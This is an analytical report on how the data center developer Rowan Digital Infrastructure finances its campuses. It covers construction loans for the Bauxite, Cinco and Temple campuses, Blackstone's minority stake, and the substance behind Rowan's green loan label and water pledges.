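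|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bauxite I | January 2025 | 975 | 231 | 4.2 |
| Bauxite II | February 2025 | 1,240 | 231 | 5.4 |
| Bauxite III | September 2025 | 925 | 164 | 5.6 |
| Bauxite, all phases | | 3,140 | 626 | 5.0 |
| Cinco | February 2026 | 551 | 300 | 1.8 |
| Temple | May 2026 | 2,900 | 300 | 9.7 |

The figure for Bauxite II is the 626 MW that Quinbrook gives for the campus minus the capacity of the other two phases. It is consistent with the four buildings of 55 to 66 MW that Davis Polk lists.

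For each megawatt, Rowan borrowed more than five times as much at Temple as at Cinco.

### Bauxite, Maryland

Bauxite is in Quantum Frederick, a data center park on the site of the old aluminum smelter. Data Center Dynamics counts three Rowan campuses there, but Rowan treats them as phases of one campus. The first phase has four single-story buildings with 777,150 square feet, according to AlCircle's *Former Alcoa site in Maryland to be transformed*. AlCircle puts its capacity at 300 MW, but 231 MW is the better figure because it matches Rowan's own count of operating capacity. Compared with the first phase, the second is slightly larger and the third is about a quarter smaller.

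Rowan announced the first loan on 16 January 2025. MUFG and Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation (SMBC), two of Japan's largest banks, designed the loan and arranged it with Mizuho, another Japanese bank, and Canada's Scotiabank. Thirteen lenders took part, so the average share was $75 million.

The second loan followed 40 days later. The same three Japanese banks led it, and TD Securities, also Canadian, replaced Scotiabank. Rowan reported fourteen lenders, four of them new. The other ten had probably lent on the first phase. If so, three of the original lenders did not join the second loan, at least initially. A bank with an average share of both loans would have committed about $164 million to a developer that had not yet finished a hyperscale campus.

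The lead banks planned to bring in more lenders that March through a secondary syndication, in which the original banks sell parts of a loan to others after closing. A bank that commits $150 million and sells half of it can lend that $75 million again, perhaps for the same developer's next phase. A developer that borrows as quickly as Rowan therefore needs a growing group of lenders, even if its first lenders are happy with the developer.

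Societe Generale joined the three Japanese banks in leading the third loan in September 2025. By February 2026, Rowan (2026) counted more than 40 lenders over 18 months. The first two Bauxite loans had 17 of these lenders at closing. The others could have joined through the March syndication, the third phase, the 2025 company facility or Cinco, so 40 is not the number of lenders to Bauxite.

Public records point to Amazon as the tenant of the first two phases. Societe Generale adds some support by describing both as leased to "a leading global technology company", in the singular. The bank says the third phase has a long-term lease with an investment-grade hyperscaler, which could be the same company or another.

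Rowan handed over Bauxite I in late 2025. Quinbrook expected the second phase in 2026 and the third in 2027. In October 2026, Rowan's website still listed only 230 MW as operational, too little to include Bauxite II. Rowan may have finished some of Bauxite II's buildings without counting them, since a tenant can need months to install its equipment. Societe Generale expects Bauxite III to stabilize later in 2027, meaning that it will be finished, occupied and earning its normal rent.

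### Why Rowan borrowed for Bauxite in phases

Construction banks require a lease, permits and a building contract, and on a large campus a developer tends to get these one phase at a time. The third phase also had the most difficult land, since it is the only one of Rowan's three parcels inside the smelter's former operating area. The Maryland Department of the Environment oversees its cleanup under an environmental covenant, which legally restricts how the owner can use the land. Before lending $925 million there, a bank would want to know what Rowan had to do about the soil.

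Waiting also gave Rowan a finished campus to show the banks. Bauxite I reached substantial completion about two months before the third loan was announced. The lenders to the first phase had no finished Rowan campus to inspect.

Separate loans also make it easier to sell or refinance one phase, because the owner doesn't need the consent of the other phases' lenders unless the contracts tie the loans together. Bauxite III has its own borrower, and Bauxite II probably does too, although Davis Polk identifies its borrower only as Rowan Digital Infrastructure.

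Lower fees were at most a small reason. Banks charge a fee on money they have promised but not yet paid out. At an illustrative rate of 0.5 percent a year, arranging the $925 million eight months earlier would have cost Rowan about $3 million.

Debt per megawatt rose by a third from Bauxite I to Bauxite III, while floor space per megawatt grew by only 7 percent, so larger buildings explain little of the increase. Rowan has not explained it. Equipment may have become more expensive, and in the third phase Rowan had to clean up the land and spread its fixed costs over fewer megawatts. The banks may also have agreed to lend a larger share of the cost.

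Rowan got the later loans sooner after starting work, however. It waited about five months for the first, but it announced the Bauxite II loan in February 2025, the month it broke ground, and the Bauxite III loan in September, a month after breaking ground. The banks already knew the park, the grid connection and the developer. At a new campus they have to start their assessment again, and Rowan waited about five months at both Cinco and Temple.

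### Cinco, Texas

Cinco is on 440 acres near Lytle, in Medina County, west of San Antonio. Rowan (2025) describes the customer as a "Top 5 US technology company", and GovTech reported that the company will use the campus for cloud storage and AI. AEP Texas, the local utility, confirmed in *Data Center Groundbreaking; Huge Investment in Uvalde's Tech Future* (2025) that it would supply the power.

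TD and Mizuho designed the loan, which Rowan announced on 11 February 2026. Huntington National Bank and ICBC, a Chinese state-owned bank, helped them arrange it, and Lloyds had a smaller role. Mizuho is the only bank that Rowan named among the leaders of all three Bauxite loans and this one. Rowan did not list MUFG or SMBC, which had led every Bauxite loan. They may already have held as much Rowan debt as they wanted, and SMBC was about to lead a much larger loan at Temple.

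Nearly all of the $551 million is a term loan. The $15 million for letters of credit is revolving, so when a utility returns one letter, the banks can issue another. Davis Polk lawyers also worked on ISDA contracts, the standard agreements for derivatives. This suggests the project company was fixing its interest rate with swaps, a common step when a construction loan has a floating rate.

#### Has there been a second loan?

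Rowan called the February closing "initial" and said the money would support the first of many phases. This could mean that the first 300 MW needed another loan, or only that Rowan would borrow again for the rest of the campus, which Quinbrook expects to reach 1 GW in total.

Rowan's totals make a second Cinco loan by late May unlikely. When it announced the Temple financing, Rowan said it had borrowed $4.4 billion across three projects under its green label. Bauxite III, the known Cinco loan and Temple add up to $4.38 billion, so, allowing for rounding, any further Cinco loan with the same label could not have been much more than $100 million. Milbank, Rowan's law firm, also listed only one Cinco financing on 4 June. Rowan borrowed the November money at company level, so it is not a second construction loan for Cinco, although Rowan might spend some of it there.

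#### When the power arrives

Quinbrook expected Rowan to deliver the first 300 MW phase in late 2026. But in January 2026, a Rowan representative told a local meeting that the campus would have 60 MW of power by the middle of the year, 150 MW in September and the full 300 MW only in 2028, Perkins reports in *Go Medina crowd hears data center presentation*. If that schedule holds, the tenant will have at most half the planned power for a year or more after the buildings are ready.

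The amount of power available matters to the lenders if the rent depends on it. Many data center leases charge by the megawatt, so a tenant with half its power might owe half its rent. Rowan has not published the terms of this lease.

According to GovTech, Rowan also expected Cinco to begin operating 18 to 24 months after groundbreaking, which means in 2027. Handing over the buildings in late 2026 would fit a powered shell, because the customer needs the months before opening to install its own cooling and electrical systems.

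### Temple, Texas

The Temple campus covers about 700 acres along Bob White Road, between Austin and Waco, and gets its power from the utility Oncor. According to Rowan's *Temple*, the company began due diligence in spring 2025, went through public hearings in September and started building late that year. Rowan saved time by transferring existing power infrastructure to the site.

SMBC was the left lead arranger of the loan, according to White & Case. The bank with that title usually runs the deal. Rowan did not name the other lenders. White & Case describes the $2.9 billion as "credit facilities", in the plural, so part of it may be for letters of credit, as at Cinco. Rowan rounded the total to $3 billion in its headline.

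#### The "minimum $700 million"

In January 2026, Rowan described Temple as an investment of at least $700 million. Less than five months later, it borrowed more than four times that amount for the same 300 MW.

The $700 million figure comes from a tax agreement. Boyd's *Temple Okays Just Under $16M in Incentives for Data Center Builder* reports that the city of Temple agreed to waive half the property tax on the site's improvements for ten years if the project company invested at least that much and created 40 full-time jobs. A developer has good reason to promise a sum it is sure to exceed, since it could lose the tax break if it fell short. The figure also looks standard, since Rowan gave the same minimum for another site in the city, according to Connect CRE's *Rowan Adds to Temple Data Center Locations*.

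Other accounts left out the word "minimum". The city's development corporation, Temple EDC (2025), had already announced "a $700 million hyperscale data center campus", and Taylor Williams, in *Rowan Digital Infrastructure Receives $3B in Construction Financing for Data Center Campus*, cited a local report that put the cost of the first phase at $700 million. That can't be the cost of what the banks are financing, because they would not lend $2.9 billion on a $700 million project.

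A low minimum may not be the whole explanation. Boyd puts the potential cost of the campus at $1.2 billion, which is still less than half the loan. Rowan may have planned a powered shell in 2025 and switched to a turnkey campus once it had settled the customer's requirements. Such a switch would fit the project's delays. In September 2025, Temple EDC expected completion in fall 2026, but by January Rowan expected operations in 2027, and Quinbrook now says late 2027. Rowan has not confirmed a switch, and slow equipment deliveries could also have caused the delays.

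#### What the loan covers

The loan probably covers two of the six buildings Rowan wants to build in Temple. Connect CRE's *Rowan Closes on 3rd Temple Data Center Deal* describes the 300 MW project, with about a million square feet of buildings, as the first of three planned campuses. Oladimeji (2026) reported in July that Rowan had filed plans for a second, 500,000-square-foot building there. Two buildings of that size would total a million square feet, and three such campuses would have six buildings.

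Rowan planned to build the second one between August 2026 and August 2027. The first is also due in 2027, so none of the campus was operating when Rowan announced the company-level financing in November.

### Does turnkey construction explain the gap?

Rowan has said that Temple is turnkey, but not what kind of building it is delivering at Cinco. If Cinco is a powered shell, the difference between the two loans should be close to the price of cooling and electrical systems. Two other Texas projects give a rough idea of that price.

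The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026) for TX12, a data center in San Antonio, gives an estimate of $448 million for fitting out 96 MW, or $4.67 million per megawatt. The department also lists two empty shells in Lockhart, south of Austin, at $400 million for 760,000 square feet, or $526 per square foot. Temple has about 3,300 square feet per megawatt, so shells at that price would cost $1.75 million per megawatt.

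| | $ million per MW |
|---|---:|
| Shell, at the Lockhart price | 1.75 |
| Fit-out, at the TX12 price | 4.67 |
| Shell and fit-out | 6.42 |
| Temple's debt | 9.67 |
| Difference | 3.25 |

Cinco's debt of $1.84 million per megawatt is close to the price of a shell and far below that of a finished data center. Banks rarely lend the whole cost, so the total investment must be higher, but Cinco is still likely to be a powered shell.

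It also helps explain the very different prices local papers have printed for Cinco. Devine News' *Project Cinco reinvestment zone approved by Lytle council* called it a $500 million facility, which is about the price of shells for 300 MW. Riecher's *$2.1 Billion "hyperscaler"* put the campus at $2.1 billion when the county approved its tax break. At 300 MW, that is $7 million per megawatt, so it may include the customer's fit-out or later phases. Rowan's own "minimum $900 million" is less useful as a building budget because its representative described it in January 2026 as investment over 20 years.

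Fit-out at the TX12 price would account for only about 60 percent of the gap between Temple and Cinco, or a little under half if the banks financed 80 percent of the fit-out cost.

#### Costs missing from the estimates

Some of the difference is probably costs that the Texas filings leave out. Developers submit these estimates for a review of disabled access, so they have little reason to include land, substations, financing costs or a reserve for overruns. The filing for Temple's second building lists an estimated cost of $780 million. If the first building costs the same, the two would total $1.56 billion, or 54 percent of the loan.

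Interest is one of the missing costs, because a building earns no rent during construction and lenders often let the borrower pay interest out of the loan. If Rowan drew the $2.9 billion evenly over 18 months at 7 percent, the interest would be about $150 million, or $0.5 million per megawatt, which is less than a sixth of the unexplained difference. The type of computers could account for more, because dense AI equipment needs more elaborate cooling than ordinary cloud servers. Rowan has not said which the Temple customer will install.

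Temple's debt is not unusual for a finished data center. Milbank (2025) describes a $1.15 billion loan for a 120 MW campus in Georgia, or $9.6 million per megawatt. Part of that money prepares the campus for another 80 MW, though, and dividing by the full 200 MW gives $5.75 million per megawatt.

#### Different shares of the cost

Debt per megawatt is also a poor measure of cost when banks finance different shares of each project. If they lent 60 percent of Cinco's cost and 85 percent of Temple's, Cinco would have cost about $3.1 million per megawatt and Temple $11.4 million. Temple would still be almost four times as expensive per megawatt, so the different loan shares could explain some of the gap but far from all of it.

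#### Different megawatts

The campuses' megawatt figures may not measure the same thing. Bauxite's 626 MW is the supply from the grid. If cooling and other equipment took 13 percent of it, the debt would be $5.8 million per megawatt of computing instead of $5.0 million. Rowan does not specify whether the figures for its two Texas campuses measure grid supply or computing power. A 15 percent difference is too small to explain the gap between $1.8 million and $9.7 million per megawatt.

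A bigger correction would be needed if the Cinco loan covered only the first 150 MW of power. The debt would then be $3.7 million per megawatt, twice the price of a shell. This seems less likely, because Davis Polk, which advised the lenders, describes the loan as financing a 300 MW data center. But it remains possible, because Rowan called the closing "initial" and the power supply comes in two stages.

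#### Where Bauxite fits

Bauxite does not fit neatly into either category, shell or turnkey building. Amazon is to install and run the backup generators at Bauxite II, so Rowan is not delivering everything, but the campus carries nearly three times as much debt per megawatt as a shell costs.

The Bauxite and Temple campuses have similar floor area per megawatt (about 3,500 and 3,300 square feet), but Bauxite has about half as much debt per square foot ($1,430 against $2,900). The difference in debt therefore comes mostly from what is inside the buildings, the cost of the sites or the share of each project that the banks financed.

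Rowan may be supplying some of the electrical and cooling systems at Bauxite and leaving the rest to the tenant. When the Maryland Department of the Environment ordered the generator work at Bauxite I to stop, it addressed the order to Rowan as the owner's representative, although Amazon had applied for the permit. It is unclear who was paying for the work, but the developer's and tenant's jobs can evidently overlap on one site. If Rowan is supplying only some of the systems, that would explain why the Bauxite loan falls between Cinco's and Temple's, even if Maryland land and labor are not especially expensive.

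### What the construction loans cannot pay for

Rowan can't use the unspent part of the Temple loan to buy land in Oregon or pay a utility deposit in Virginia, so the parent can be short of money for its next site even with $6.6 billion of construction debt.

Rowan also announced the financing only after working on the Temple campus for about a year, including roughly five months of construction. If the campus costs $3.6 billion and Rowan completed only 5 percent of the work in those months, it would have needed about $180 million from other sources for that work alone, more than half of the 2025 company facility.

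If banks financed 80 percent of all three campuses, the total cost would be about $8.2 billion and the owner's share would be $1.65 billion, slightly more than the November financing. Construction banks usually want the owner to put its money in first, so Rowan and its shareholders have probably already provided most of their share for these campuses. They will need to contribute a similar share for the next ones, which will be a large sum at turnkey prices.

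The loans also exclude land for later phases, unless the banks have agreed to include it. Quinbrook says Rowan controls more than 1,350 acres around Temple. The campus with the loan takes up about 700, so Rowan needs other money to hold the remaining 650 or so, and to pay for permits and designs there before it knows whether it can build. Mariah Williams (2026) reported in *Rowan Digital Infrastructure pursues final planned data center in Temple* that in August 2026 the sixth Temple building still needed the city council's approval.

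Construction loans also don't help with a building that has lost its tenant. Before Bauxite, Rowan built a separate data center in Temple called Moriah, which it completed in 2023. The tenant left in 2024, and Rowan now plans to repurpose the site, according to Oladimeji. Until a new customer signs a lease, Rowan would have to pay for the conversion with its shareholders' money or company-level debt.

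## Blackstone's minority stake

On 9 April 2026, Quinbrook and Blackstone announced that funds affiliated with Blackstone had bought a "significant minority stake" in Rowan. They called the deal a strategic recapitalization, a broad term for a change in who finances a company and how. Quinbrook's *Rowan Digital Infrastructure Announces Strategic Recapitalization* (2026) does not give the price or size of the stake.

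Rowan's chief executive, Daitch (2026), told customers and staff the same day in *Rowan Digital Infrastructure Announces Strategic Recapitalization* that the money would support new and existing sites, but added no terms. The law firms on the two sides also added no terms in their announcements, Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Quinbrook on Strategic Recapitalization of Rowan Digital Infrastructure* (2026) and Simpson Thacher's *Blackstone Acquires Significant Minority Stake in Rowan Digital Infrastructure* (2026).

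### Where the 49 percent and $3.8 billion come from

Both figures originally came from The Information, a subscription news site that covers the technology industry. On 2 April, a week before the announcement, Pau (2026) reported in *Blackstone Extends the Data Center Buying Spree* that Blackstone had agreed to buy 49 percent of Rowan. The deal would "likely" value Rowan at about $3.8 billion, excluding debt. Pau cited unnamed people with knowledge of the deal.

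The $3.8 billion is a valuation of the whole company. At that valuation, a 49 percent stake would be worth about $1.86 billion, though this figure is calculated, not reported.

Other outlets repeated the figures, some without attribution, but added no evidence for them. The headline of Newsquawk's *Blackstone (BX) extends data centre buying spree* credits The Information, but w.media's *Blackstone acquires 49 percent stake in Rowan Digital Infrastructure* states the percentage as fact. New Project Media's *Blackstone has USD 25bn of near-term opportunities in sights* calls the $3.8 billion an "enterprise value, excluding debt", which is contradictory because enterprise value normally includes debt.

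In late March, The Information's *Blackstone Nears Deal to Buy Data Center Firm Rowan* had put Rowan's likely value much higher, at more than $10 billion including debt. If the equity was worth $3.8 billion, the debt must have been over $6.2 billion, but Rowan had announced only about $4 billion of loans by then. Adding the $2.9 billion Temple loan would bring equity and debt to about $10.7 billion. Rowan announced that loan on 27 May, according to its *News & Perspectives*, but people familiar with its finances could have known about it in March. They may also have had a higher equity value in mind.

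Pau groups Rowan with more mature developers that have lower valuations than AI specialists such as CoreWeave and Crusoe. Bankers and lawyers told Pau that these developers are less risky because they also build for ordinary cloud computing. If AI companies stopped leasing, Rowan would still have other work to bid for, although its biggest potential customers buy for both AI and cloud computing.

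### How much of the money reached Rowan

If Blackstone bought new shares from Rowan, the company received cash it could spend on new sites. Any money Blackstone paid for existing shares went to the owners who sold them. Many deals include both kinds of purchase.

Quinbrook and Blackstone have not disclosed how much of Blackstone's investment went to Rowan for new shares. If the press figures are right and $3.8 billion is Rowan's value after the deal, Rowan could have received anything from nothing to $1.86 billion. If $3.8 billion is the value before any new money, the upper limit is $3.65 billion, which is what Blackstone would have had to put in to own 49 percent through new shares alone.

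Some evidence suggests that the deal brought in new money. The Information reported in March that Rowan had considered raising capital, and the April announcement described the deal as strengthening "the company's capacity to finance its growth pipeline". That wording would also fit a promise by Blackstone to contribute later.

Quinbrook probably needed help paying for Rowan's growth. Its Net Zero Power Fund, which invests in data centers, solar farms and batteries, closed in 2024 with $3 billion of commitments, according to ION Analytics' *Quinbrook seeks minority investor*. The rough estimate of $1.65 billion for the owner's share of Bauxite, Cinco and Temple is more than half of the fund.

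But Quinbrook also had reasons to take cash out. Pau reports that Quinbrook had been in advanced talks to sell a stake in Rowan to the investment firm Sixth Street, which backed out in March. S&P Global's *Portfolio company minority stake sales rise as liquidity pressure intensifies* (2026) explains that private equity funds often sell minority stakes to return money to their investors without giving up control. Such a sale also puts a price on the rest of the holding. That would be useful to Quinbrook, which has launched a successor to the Net Zero fund and is looking for an investor in its own management business.

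Another existing investor, University Pension Plan Ontario, could also have sold. The Canadian pension fund invested alongside Quinbrook in August 2024, also on undisclosed terms, according to Quinbrook's *UPP invests in data center developer Rowan Digital Infrastructure* (2024).

A mix of new money and payments to owners seems most likely. The company-level financing Rowan announced seven months later doesn't settle the question, since a developer with a 6 GW pipeline could use both equity and debt.

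### What equity does for Rowan's lenders

Rowan's shareholders take losses before its lenders do, so the more its shares are worth, the further its assets can fall in value before the lenders lose anything.

The reported valuation roughly indicates the size of this cushion. This illustrative calculation assumes that Rowan has drawn all $6.6 billion of its construction loans and the full $1.5 billion of November financing, has no other debt, and has spent the new money on assets worth what it paid for them. Adding $3.8 billion of equity gives total assets of $11.9 billion.

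| Fall in asset value | Assets left ($ billion) | Project lenders recover | Company-level lenders recover | Left for shareholders |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 11.9 | 6.6 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| 10 percent | 10.7 | 6.6 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 25 percent | 8.9 | 6.6 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 40 percent | 7.1 | 6.6 | 0.5 | 0 |

A fall of about 32 percent in the value of the assets would wipe out the equity. After a 40 percent fall, the company-level lenders would recover about a third of their money. These results depend heavily on the valuation. If the equity were worth half the reported figure, a 19 percent fall would wipe it out.

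The table treats Rowan's campuses as a single pool, but their debts are separate, so the parent's lenders could do better than it shows if the losses were concentrated at one campus. Suppose Temple is worth $3.6 billion and has a $2.9 billion loan. If it became worthless, the parent would lose its $700 million of equity, and the banks would bear the other $2.9 billion unless the parent had guaranteed the loan.

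A valuation also protects lenders less reliably than cash does. Part of the $3.8 billion presumably reflects profits that Blackstone expects from sites without a tenant, and that part would shrink quickly if hyperscalers stopped leasing, just when the company-level lenders needed it. Any new cash that Blackstone put into Rowan increased the lenders' cushion, while money paid to existing owners only showed lenders what an experienced buyer thought the shares were worth.

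#### Would the owners add more money?

Shareholders often rescue a company that runs short of cash if their shares are still valuable. If Rowan needed $200 million to avoid a default and its equity was worth $2 billion, the owners would have good reason to put in the money. If the equity was worthless, most of the $200 million would benefit the lenders, and the owners might prefer to let Rowan default.

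Quinbrook and Blackstone have no duty to pay unless they have promised to. Such a promise might be an equity commitment letter, which obliges an investor to provide a set sum, or a guarantee that a building will be finished. They mentioned neither in their April announcement.

A lender to Rowan can't count on the $1.3 trillion that Blackstone manages. Most of that money belongs to clients in separate funds, and only the funds that bought the stake would normally have a reason to support Rowan. A second group of owners still helps the lender, because one group may have cash when the other doesn't.

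### Who controls Rowan

Quinbrook's co-founder David Scaysbrook was still Rowan's chairman, and Daitch its chief executive, when the deal was announced. Press accounts of the shareholders' powers seem to conflict. One of Pau's sources expected Blackstone to gain "strong control rights", while Newsline's *Blackstone acquires 49% stake in Rowan Digital Infrastructure* (2026) reported that Quinbrook would keep operational control.

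A large minority investor commonly gets board seats and a veto over major decisions such as the annual budget, new borrowing, a sale of the company or the choice of chief executive. The majority owner can still run the business day to day. If Blackstone has a veto over borrowing, Rowan would have needed its consent for the company-level loans.

Quinbrook may not be the largest shareholder, even if Blackstone holds only the reported 49 percent. The other owners would have 51 percent in total. If the Ontario pension fund and any other investors held more than 2 percent, Quinbrook's own share would be smaller than Blackstone's. Quinbrook might still vote the pension fund's shares, since managers often hold such co-investments in a vehicle they control.

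Buying just under half of a company can also avoid the need for its lenders' consent. Loan agreements often let lenders demand repayment if someone new takes control of the borrower. If Blackstone later bought out Quinbrook, it might have to negotiate with Rowan's 40 or more lenders.

In a June 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Blackstone for some of the missing information: the acquisition terms, decision-making arrangements and any changes in financial structure for every data center company in which it has invested (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She did not name Rowan, but a complete answer would have to include it.

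### Blackstone's other data centers

Rowan is a small part of Blackstone's data center business. Pau puts Blackstone's data center assets at about $130 billion, with slightly more than that in development. A 49 percent stake at the reported valuation would be worth less than 1.5 percent of the existing assets.

QTS, an American developer that Blackstone bought in 2021 for about $10 billion, is Rowan's closest competitor within the group. QTS has increased its leased capacity fourteenfold since then, and the two companies could compete for the same land, grid connections and tenants. AirTrunk, which Blackstone agreed to buy in 2024 in a deal valued at about $16 billion, is less of a rival because it builds in Australia and Asia.

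Blackstone's interests could overlap in Virginia, for example. Quinbrook says it and Blackstone plan to develop new Rowan campuses in Virginia, Oregon and Texas. Warren's letter cites an estimate that Blackstone controls as much as 1,000 MW of data center demand in Virginia, and notes that the firm recently bought a power plant there. Blackstone could use what it knows about the local grid to help Rowan. It could also steer a promising site or customer to QTS, where it would not have to share the profit with Quinbrook.

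In June 2026, Blackstone also agreed to take $2.3 billion of shares in Digital Realty, another large data center company. The shares were part of the $3.5 billion payment for Blackstone's interest in three Northern Virginia data centers, according to Simpson Thacher's *Blackstone to Sell Interest in Three Northern Virginia Data Centers* (2026).

Blackstone could also change how much risk Rowan takes. A person familiar with Blackstone's thinking told Pau that the firm often signs leases of at least 15 years with hyperscalers before starting construction. Rowan already builds for committed customers, so Blackstone is more likely to affect how much Rowan spends on land and power before a customer signs. A cautious shareholder might want fewer sites than the 6 GW pipeline implies.

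#### A possible buyer for finished campuses

Blackstone now manages a company that might buy Rowan's finished campuses. Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust raised $1.75 billion in its IPO and began trading on 14 May 2026 (Clodfelter, 2026, *Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust raises $1.75b in IPO*). The trust aims to buy new buildings on long leases to creditworthy hyperscalers, and its target markets include Maryland and Austin.

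Bauxite looks like a good match. The trust is looking for buildings of roughly 20 to 100 MW, according to New Project Media, and those in the second Bauxite phase are 55 to 66 MW each. Temple is within reach of Austin, but its first 300 MW will probably be in two buildings, so each would be larger than the trust's usual range.

The trust's first purchase suggests what prices it might pay. In November it agreed to buy 75 percent of two ventures that own 13 Amazon powered shells, in a deal worth about $5 billion. The capitalization rate, which is a property's yearly income after operating costs divided by its price, was 7 percent, according to *AWS sells majority stake in data centers to Blackstone for $5 billion* (Rojas, 2026). At that rate, a campus earning $100 million a year would sell for about $1.43 billion. Repaying a $975 million construction loan, the size of the one for Bauxite I,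 would leave about $450 million before taxes and fees. Rowan could put that money into new sites or pay it to its owners.

However, the trust would first need more money. Its long-term target is debt of about 40 percent of its total value, so the $1.75 billion it raised would support roughly $2.9 billion of property, well below the value of its first deal. It might also hesitate to buy more buildings leased to Amazon, the apparent tenant of two Bauxite phases. CoStar's *Blackstone launches data center REIT during AI boom* notes that the trust has warned its investors about depending on a few tenants.

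Any such sale would put Blackstone on both sides. It would want a high price as a shareholder in Rowan, but it would have a duty to avoid overpaying as manager of the trust. It also earns fees that rise with the trust's market value, so it has a reason to make the trust bigger. Quinbrook could protect itself by insisting on bids from other buyers.

Blackstone might also lend to Rowan. It has lent more than $10 billion to developers and operators of data centers and other digital infrastructure, according to the prospectus of Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust. If one of its credit funds lent to Rowan, that fund would be repaid before the Blackstone funds that own shares. In a crisis, Blackstone might then have less reason to put in new equity, because it could recover part of its money as a lender.

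## The green label and Rowan's promises to communities

Rowan calls its campuses sustainable, and about two thirds of its $6.6 billion of construction debt carries a green label. It has also promised to save water, protect other electricity customers from higher bills and pay for local projects. Lenders, utilities and cities can enforce some of these promises through contracts. The rest depend on Rowan's wish to protect its reputation, which matters because local officials can refuse its permits.

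### What a green loan requires

A green loan is an ordinary loan with a restriction on how the borrower spends the money. Under the market's voluntary standard, the Green Loan Principles, the borrower spends it on projects with environmental benefits, explains how it chooses them, tracks the money and reports to its lenders, usually once a year. The interest rate doesn't normally depend on the project's environmental results.

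Each borrower writes its own framework and sets its own thresholds. For data centers, a common measure is power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the total electricity a site uses divided by the electricity its computers use. If the limit were 1.5, a campus drawing 300 MW would have to deliver at least 200 MW to its computers. PUE doesn't account for the source of the electricity, so a campus running on coal power can score as well as one running on wind.

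When Rowan announced its three green loans, it named the framework and its rating but did not give the efficiency limit, the other rules for eligible projects, the reporting schedule or the penalty for a breach. Usually, if a project no longer meets the rules, the borrower has to stop calling the loan green, but lenders can demand early repayment only if the loan agreement makes the breach a default. Lying to lenders about the project is riskier, because most loan agreements treat a serious false statement as a default.

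The green label may appeal to borrowers mainly because it gives them a larger choice of lenders. Moody's Ratings' *Sustainable debt finds a niche in data centers* predicts that more green frameworks will include data centers as borrowers look for new investors. Any saving on interest is likely to be small. For example, a discount of 0.05 percentage points on $4.4 billion would save Rowan about $2.2 million a year.

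### What the "Strong" rating measures

Rowan's framework for green spending has a "Strong" rating from Sustainalytics, a research firm owned by Morningstar. This isn't a credit rating, and it doesn't certify any particular building.

The firm's opinions on other companies show how it arrives at such a rating. For Intersect, an energy company, Sustainalytics (2025) scored how much three categories of spending contribute to sustainability: renewable energy, energy efficiency, and energy efficiency combined with digital infrastructure. It weighted the three scores equally and rated the average "Strong". Under this method, a borrower could raise its average by listing solar farms in its framework, even if it then spent all the money on data centers. Rowan's announcements don't make clear whether its framework covers anything besides data centers.

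Sustainalytics separately assesses whether a framework follows the market's principles. Its *Second Party Opinion Flexential Green Finance Framework* (2025), on another Denver data center company, calls the opinion "point-in-time" and says the firm considered non-public information. Sustainalytics' previous opinion on Flexential was almost four years old by then. A borrower can therefore keep using a rating for years while its business changes.

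Borrowers usually pay for these opinions, and the banks involved have an interest in closing the deal. TD, for example, was green loan advisor on the Cinco loan and one of the two banks that led it.

### Which of Rowan's loans are green

The loans for Bauxite III ($925 million), Cinco ($551 million) and Temple (about $2.9 billion) make up the $4.4 billion of green debt that Rowan reported in May 2026. In February, Rowan called the rules for the Cinco loan its "Green Loan Framework". The debt reported in May must fall under the same framework, because it adds up to $4.4 billion only if Cinco is included.

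The first two Bauxite loans, worth $2.2 billion, came before the framework. Every construction loan Rowan has announced since then has the green label, so the framework has not visibly excluded any campus that Rowan wanted to build.

The November financing probably doesn't carry a green label. Rowan put "Green Financing" in the headline of its Temple announcement, but the headline and summary that POWER Magazine carried in November used "sustainable" only to describe Rowan's campuses. The full release may mention a label. Rowan didn't call its 2025 company facility green either, although it announced a green construction loan in the same press release. Company-level debt is also harder to label, because a lender to one campus can check the design of the buildings, while a company-level lender may be paying for land and utility deposits before there is a design. A green financing framework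 can still allow such spending.

### Can a building on grid power be green?

The main criticism of green data center loans is that the label can cover a building running on ordinary grid power. Gas plants generate more electricity than any other source, both in Texas and on the regional grid that serves Maryland. A large new customer can keep old fossil fuel plants running longer, even if its building is efficient.

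Defenders reply that hyperscalers will build somewhere anyway, so lenders do some good by favoring efficient buildings. The grid may become cleaner over a building's life, and the customer can pay for new wind and solar farms. The power supply can also count in a rating. S&P Global Ratings' *No Deal, Big Gaps* lists emissions from a data center's electricity among the main things the firm considers, along with water use and energy efficiency.

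This defense depends on each campus's power supply, and Rowan has published little about that. It didn't name a wind farm, solar farm or other clean source in any of its three green loan announcements. All three campuses have grid connections. Oncor and AEP Texas, the utilities for Temple and Cinco, own power lines rather than power plants, so the customer's electricity contract determines which generators get paid. Rowan hasn't published those contracts, and its tenants may sign them instead of Rowan.

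Rowan used to promise more about green energy than it does now. Temple EDC's *Specialist Data Center Site Developer Makes A $300 Million Connection in Temple*, which announced an earlier project, calls the company "Rowan Green Data" and describes it as working with clients to ensure that campuses run on green energy. In the Frederick chamber of commerce directory, Rowan says only that it works "whenever possible" with hyperscalers committed to 100 percent renewable energy. In July 2026, it wrote that it "evaluates" options such as on-site generation and storage.

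Even a commitment to 100 percent renewable energy can leave a campus dependent on gas. A company usually meets it by buying enough certificates to match its electricity use for the year, with each certificate representing one megawatt-hour of renewable generation. It can buy certificates from a solar farm and still use gas power every night. Matching each hour's use with clean generation in the same hour is stricter but more expensive.

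Rowan has more control over the buildings. Roberts links to a Rowan article reporting a 23 percent cut in embodied carbon at Bauxite I, which is the emissions from making the materials and constructing the buildings. The saving is small compared with the emissions from the buildings' electricity. If construction would otherwise have emitted a metric ton of carbon dioxide per square meter, the cut would save about 17,000 tons across the phase's 777,150 square feet. At full capacity, on electricity that emits 0.35 tons per megawatt-hour, the buildings would cause that much in about nine days.

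The tenant often chooses the backup generators. Rowan could promise clean backup power at Bauxite II, for example, only if Amazon agreed. Rowan didn't mention backup power when it announced the Cinco and Temple loans.

### Water at Cinco and Temple

Water is a sensitive subject at Cinco because the region relies on the Edwards Aquifer. On 4 February 2026, Rowan Digital Infrastructure announced that it and its customer would help pay for a conservation program run by the Edwards Aquifer Authority, which regulates pumping from the aquifer. Quinbrook says the money will go to farm projects that use water more efficiently. The announcement describes a 250 percent water offset as an aim, although its headline presents it as a result of the investment. In principle, farms would save two and a half gallons for every gallon the project uses.

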